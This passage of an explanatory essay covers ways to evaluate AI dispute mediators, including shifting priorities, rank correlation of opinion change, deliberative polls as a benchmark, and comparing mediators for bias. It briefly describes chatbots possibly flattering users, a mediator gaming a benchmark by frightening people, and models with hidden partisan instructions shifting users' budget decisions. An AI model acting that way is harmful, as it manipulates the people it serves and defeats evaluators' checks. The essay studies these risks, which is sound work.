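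Another limitation is that GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, always with the same priorities. Half of each total therefore belongs to a program with no real stake in the outcome. Hale and Gratch chose this design because many human buyers never get angry, and they wanted disputes that needed a mediator. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used the same story with people on both sides and an untrained human mediator in 98 disputes. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator stepped in and 77% of the others, not a significant difference. Only 42% to 53% of the disputes with the AI buyer settled. The buyer is therefore probably a large part of the reason for the high impasse rates, and a mediator that can handle this buyer might do better or worse between two people.

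Hale and colleagues also found fewer impasses when the human mediator had intervened at roughly the points where a language model would have. The impasse rate was 11% in the half of disputes where the timing matched most closely and 29% in the other half. They see this as a sign of the model's promise. But a calm dispute gives no reason to intervene, so the human and the model count as matching, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway.

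### Priorities from before or after the mediation

When Hale and Gratch asked people for their priorities again afterwards, the average rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.58. If they calculated this separately for each person, it is roughly the result of someone swapping their top two issues and also their bottom two.

A change in a party's priorities during mediation can change the verdict on a settlement. Suppose Ruth gives 70 points to the tree and 30 to the path before the mediation, and the reverse afterwards. A deal that gives her half the cut she asked for and no money scores 35 on her earlier priorities and 15 on her later ones. A deal that gives her half the money and no cut scores 15 on her earlier priorities and 35 on her later ones. Whoever evaluates the mediator has to decide which set of priorities to use.

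The earlier priorities have the advantage that the mediator can't have influenced them. But people often don't know what matters to them until they discuss it, and Ruth may have cared less about the tree's height after learning that the top two metres cast most of the shade. A score based only on her earlier priorities would penalise the mediator for giving her information that changed them.

After agreeing to a deal, people tend to report priorities that make it look better. In *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004), people negotiated a student loan, with one playing the student and the other a financial aid officer. They came to like proposals more after making or accepting them. The officers also came to like proposals less when the student made them, but students did not react this way to the officers' proposals. If Colin rates his priorities after pressing "accept", he may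 well have adjusted them to fit the deal.

Such changes in preferences can also make good advice look bad. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reports that only 20.8% of negotiators accepted a computer system's suggestions for improving a deal they had already made, although by their earlier stated preferences the suggestions would have helped at least one side and hurt neither. The paper suggests that their preferences may have changed during the negotiation. It also cites an analysis of thousands of negotiations, which found that people's behaviour didn't fit their earlier preferences in about 25% of cases. People might equally have stated their preferences carelessly, or have been reluctant to reopen a deal.

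It seems best to score each settlement on both sets of priorities. If it does well on both, the choice between them doesn't matter. If it does well only on the later set, the researcher should find out what changed by asking the parties and by checking how much priorities change in similar disputes without a mediator. Hale and Gratch had a group without a mediator, but they report only one correlation for everyone, so readers can't tell whether the mediators changed people's priorities or people were inconsistent.

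### Who moved where

Political discussions rarely produce an agreement whose terms researchers can score. Researchers can still learn something from how each person's opinion moved, which a measure of convergence ignores. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before a discussion, giving it 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows three possible results, with the people in the same order.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance | Rank correlation |
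|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6.7 | |
| Everyone moves toward the middle | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| People change places | 5.5, 3.5, 6.5, 4.5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Everyone ends up closer together and higher | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 7 | 1.7 | 1 |

Variance, which measures how spread out the ratings are, falls by three quarters in every case. The agreement index used for the Habermas Machine counts only how many people are on each side of neutral, so it would stay at 0 in two of the cases and rise to 100 in the last.

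The final column is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). To calculate it, take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterwards. If *C* pairs keep their order and *D* pairs reverse it, then among *n* people

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four people make six pairs. When everyone moves toward the middle, all six keep their order, so τ is 6/6, or 1. When people change places, three pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so τ is 0. If everyone had ended up in the opposite order, τ would be −1.

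The three results suggest different explanations. If everyone moved toward the middle, a bland summary could have made them all a little less sure of themselves. If people changed places, the person who started at 2 now mildly supports the proposal and the one who started at 8 mildly opposes it, so different considerations seem to have moved them. If everyone moved up, they may have learned an important fact or read a slanted statement. τ is 1 in that case too, so researchers also have to look at the average.

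Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, applied this measure to deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In these polls, a random and representative sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then answer the survey again. Goyal and colleagues used two large polls that Stanford ran online with Meta, one in 2022 about bullying and safety in virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. Participants were randomly assigned either to deliberate or only to answer the two surveys.

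| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, surveys only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance fell | 61% | 97% | 91% | 98% |

The people who never deliberated also converged on almost every question, and in 2022 they typically converged more than the people who deliberated. Answering a survey can affect how people answer it the next time, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who tested a mediator with before-and-after surveys and no control group could have found convergence on 97% of the questions and credited the mediator with all of it.

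Deliberation brought people closer together on some questions and moved them further apart on others. In 2022, variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions. A developer who treats disagreement after a discussion as failure would have to count those 28 as failures, even though the deliberation was carefully run.

On 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, the rank correlation between the two surveys was lower among people who deliberated than among those who did not. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reconsidered their views and did not just drift together. That may be right, but much of the reordering also occurred without deliberation. In 2022, τ was 0.296 among people who did not deliberate, which means that about 35% of pairs reversed their order between the surveys, compared with about 38% among people who did. In 2023, the figures were 31% without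 deliberation and 34% with it.

Reordering can be noise because people don't answer surveys precisely. Someone with a vague opinion may choose 5 one day and 7 the next, moving past several other people on the scale without having thought about the question in between. If everyone answered at random both times, τ would be close to 0. A mediator could therefore produce a lot of reordering by thoroughly confusing people, and might produce none if it taught everyone the same useful fact. The control group shows how much reordering to expect from noise, but it can't show whether people had reasons for the remaining changes or were confused.

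Goyal and colleagues linked the transcripts of a third event, with 617 people in 116 groups, to the surveys. A language model rated whether each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal and whether it backed up its point with examples or anecdotes. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and the link was stronger when the statements came with more justification. Both patterns held among people who hadn't spoken on the topic, so people persuading themselves by speaking can't fully explain them. Whether the statements contained new ideas made no detectable difference.

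This is encouraging because it suggests that people respond to justification as well as to how many people speak for each side. But there was no control group, and the briefing materials could have affected both what people said and how their views changed. An anecdote can also persuade people without being a good reason. Researchers could run the same analysis on an AI mediator's messages after checking which of its claims are true.

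None of this helps with Ruth and Colin. Two people make a single pair, so the rank correlation can only show whether they have swapped sides.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

Deliberative polls are designed to inform people and let them hear from both sides, so researchers can also use the results as a standard. If an AI moves people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some evidence that its influence is benign. DeliberationBench, which Hewitt and colleagues built from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, applies this idea. Its appeal is that nobody has to decide in advance which way opinion on a tax ought to move, as long as they accept that deliberation is a fair way to change it.

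The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a topic from the polls, and the others talked about travel. There were 65 proposals, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month in cash and building new nuclear plants. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

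For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support after the conversations with the change in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations. This association was statistically significant for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on AI chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no sign of the association among people who had talked about travel.

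However, the spread of opinion, measured by standard deviation, rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged.

Two processes can change the average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on division. Suppose two Democrats rate a proposal 3 and two Republicans rate it 7. If deliberation raises both Democrats to 5, the average goes up by one point and the gap between the parties shrinks from 4 to 2. If a chatbot raises both Republicans to 9 instead, the average goes up by the same amount but the gap grows to 6. The chatbot would still match the deliberation if we compared only the direction in which the average moved.

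Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they have not tested this. The difference in spread is also uncertain. The rise in spread after the conversations was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Goyal and colleagues found that people converged without deliberating in some polls, including the 2023 Meta poll, which supplied about half the proposals. Part of the fall in spread in the polls may therefore have come from answering the same survey twice.

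These were conversations between one person and a chatbot, so they don't show what a mediator would do with several people who disagree. Researchers could test that by having mediated groups discuss the same proposals. If flattery explains the difference in spread, a mediator that passes on what the other side thinks might reduce division where a chatbot does not.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against using DeliberationBench as a training target, because a model could produce the same changes as a deliberative poll by quite different means. Suppose support for nuclear power had risen in the polls, and a developer rewarded a mediator for matching them. The mediator could raise its score by frightening people about blackouts, and the score would no longer be evidence that people had deliberated. An AI might also sometimes inform people better than a poll did and move them the other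 way, and training would then penalize it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time.

The standard has weaknesses. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that choice can't be completely neutral. Poll results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And most private disputes, like the one over Colin's sycamore, have no deliberative poll to compare against. The closest substitute would be to have many pairs of people work through the same staged dispute with good professional mediators, and see what range of settlements they reach.

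### Swapping the mediator

If an agreement depends mainly on what the parties want and know, similar groups should reach similar agreements whoever mediates. To test this, researchers can randomly assign groups to mediators with different leanings and compare their agreements. Parisi and colleagues found the shift away from the women's fund in their charity experiments by making a related comparison, between groups with and without a facilitator.

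*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how models with different political leanings affect individuals' decisions. The researchers had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the bias moved just as much as others. Because the researchers deliberately made the models partisan, the results show that a leaning can affect decisions, but not how far an ordinary mediator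 leans.

A swap with groups might produce results like these invented ones, in which 200 groups divide a council's transport budget between buses and roads:

| | Average share for buses | Groups that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 50% | 70% |
| Mediator A | 60% | 90% |
| Mediator B | 60% | 90% |
| Mediator C | 45% | 90% |

The three mediators are equally good if judged by agreement, but groups with mediator A gave buses 15 points more than groups with mediator C. If each row represents 50 groups whose shares typically differ from the average by about 20 points, the margin of error on a difference between two rows is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The groups were alike to begin with, so the choice of mediator must have influenced the result.

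Comparing A with C can't show which mediator is responsible for the difference between their groups. A researcher would also need to compare both with the groups that had no mediator, though even those aren't a neutral standard, because the loudest member may have steered them. The difference doesn't prove manipulation either, since mediator C may have correctly pointed out that a road costs more to repair the longer the council waits. To test for manipulation, a researcher would have to check what each mediator told people, or show each group the other mediator's reasons and see whether they change their minds.

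Finding no difference between mediators is even weaker evidence. Mediators A and B both moved groups 10 points toward buses, so a developer who compared only those two would see identical results and conclude that neither had any influence. Because the same margin of error applies, even a real difference of five points between them could easily go unnoticed.

Mediators built on different models may well lean the same way. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences between their six models in how they changed people's views, although people's opinions of the conversations differed considerably. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with those of real parties and found that leading models consistently lean left or toward the centre. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested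 18 models and found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, so switching models may not correct this.

A model's political leaning in one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another, though. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise. Most of the models over-represented the right, some smaller ones leaned left, and nearly all neglected the centre. Researchers therefore can't use a political quiz to choose mediators with different leanings, and should measure how each one leans in the kind of drafts and summaries it will write. One way is to give several mediators the same written opinions and compare their first drafts. This requires no participants, but it doesn't show what people would agree to after reading the drafts.

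Calling a mediator neutral doesn't make it a suitable baseline either. The neutral model that Fisher and colleagues used moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on policies that liberals tend to favour, such as multifamily housing. This might be bias, or people may have liked the policies once they knew what they were, since the researchers had chosen obscure topics and most people began by asking what the policy was.

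Averages can also hide who benefits. Two mediators might produce the same average payment in disputes between neighbours while one of them favours people who write well. LaFree and Rack looked for this kind of difference in small claims cases handled by human mediators and judges in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991 (*The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*). The average share of their claim that claimants received was similar overall, at 61% in mediation and 65% in court. But in mediation, men from ethnic minorities, most of them Hispanic, averaged 40% and non-Hispanic white men averaged 71%. In court, the figures were 55% and 74%.

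After LaFree and Rack adjusted for the type of case and whether people had lawyers, the gap in court was no longer significant, but minority men still got about 20 percentage points less in mediation. The mediators' ethnicity seemed to matter too, as white claimants got more when at least one of the two mediators was white. This could reflect differences between the cases unless mediators were assigned at random. The mediation figures cover only disputes that ended in a payment, so they leave out people who refused a poor offer.

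A mediator's influence is much easier to separate from differences between cases when the mediator is an AI. A developer can assign AI mediators to cases at random and change one thing at a time, such as an instruction, while keeping the model the same. The developer can also give the same mediator two copies of a dispute that differ only in the parties' names or in how fluently one of them writes. If Ruth claims £800, and the mediator's first draft proposes £300 when it reads her original text but £400 when her spelling has been corrected, the mediator is responding to her spelling, which has nothing to do with the path.
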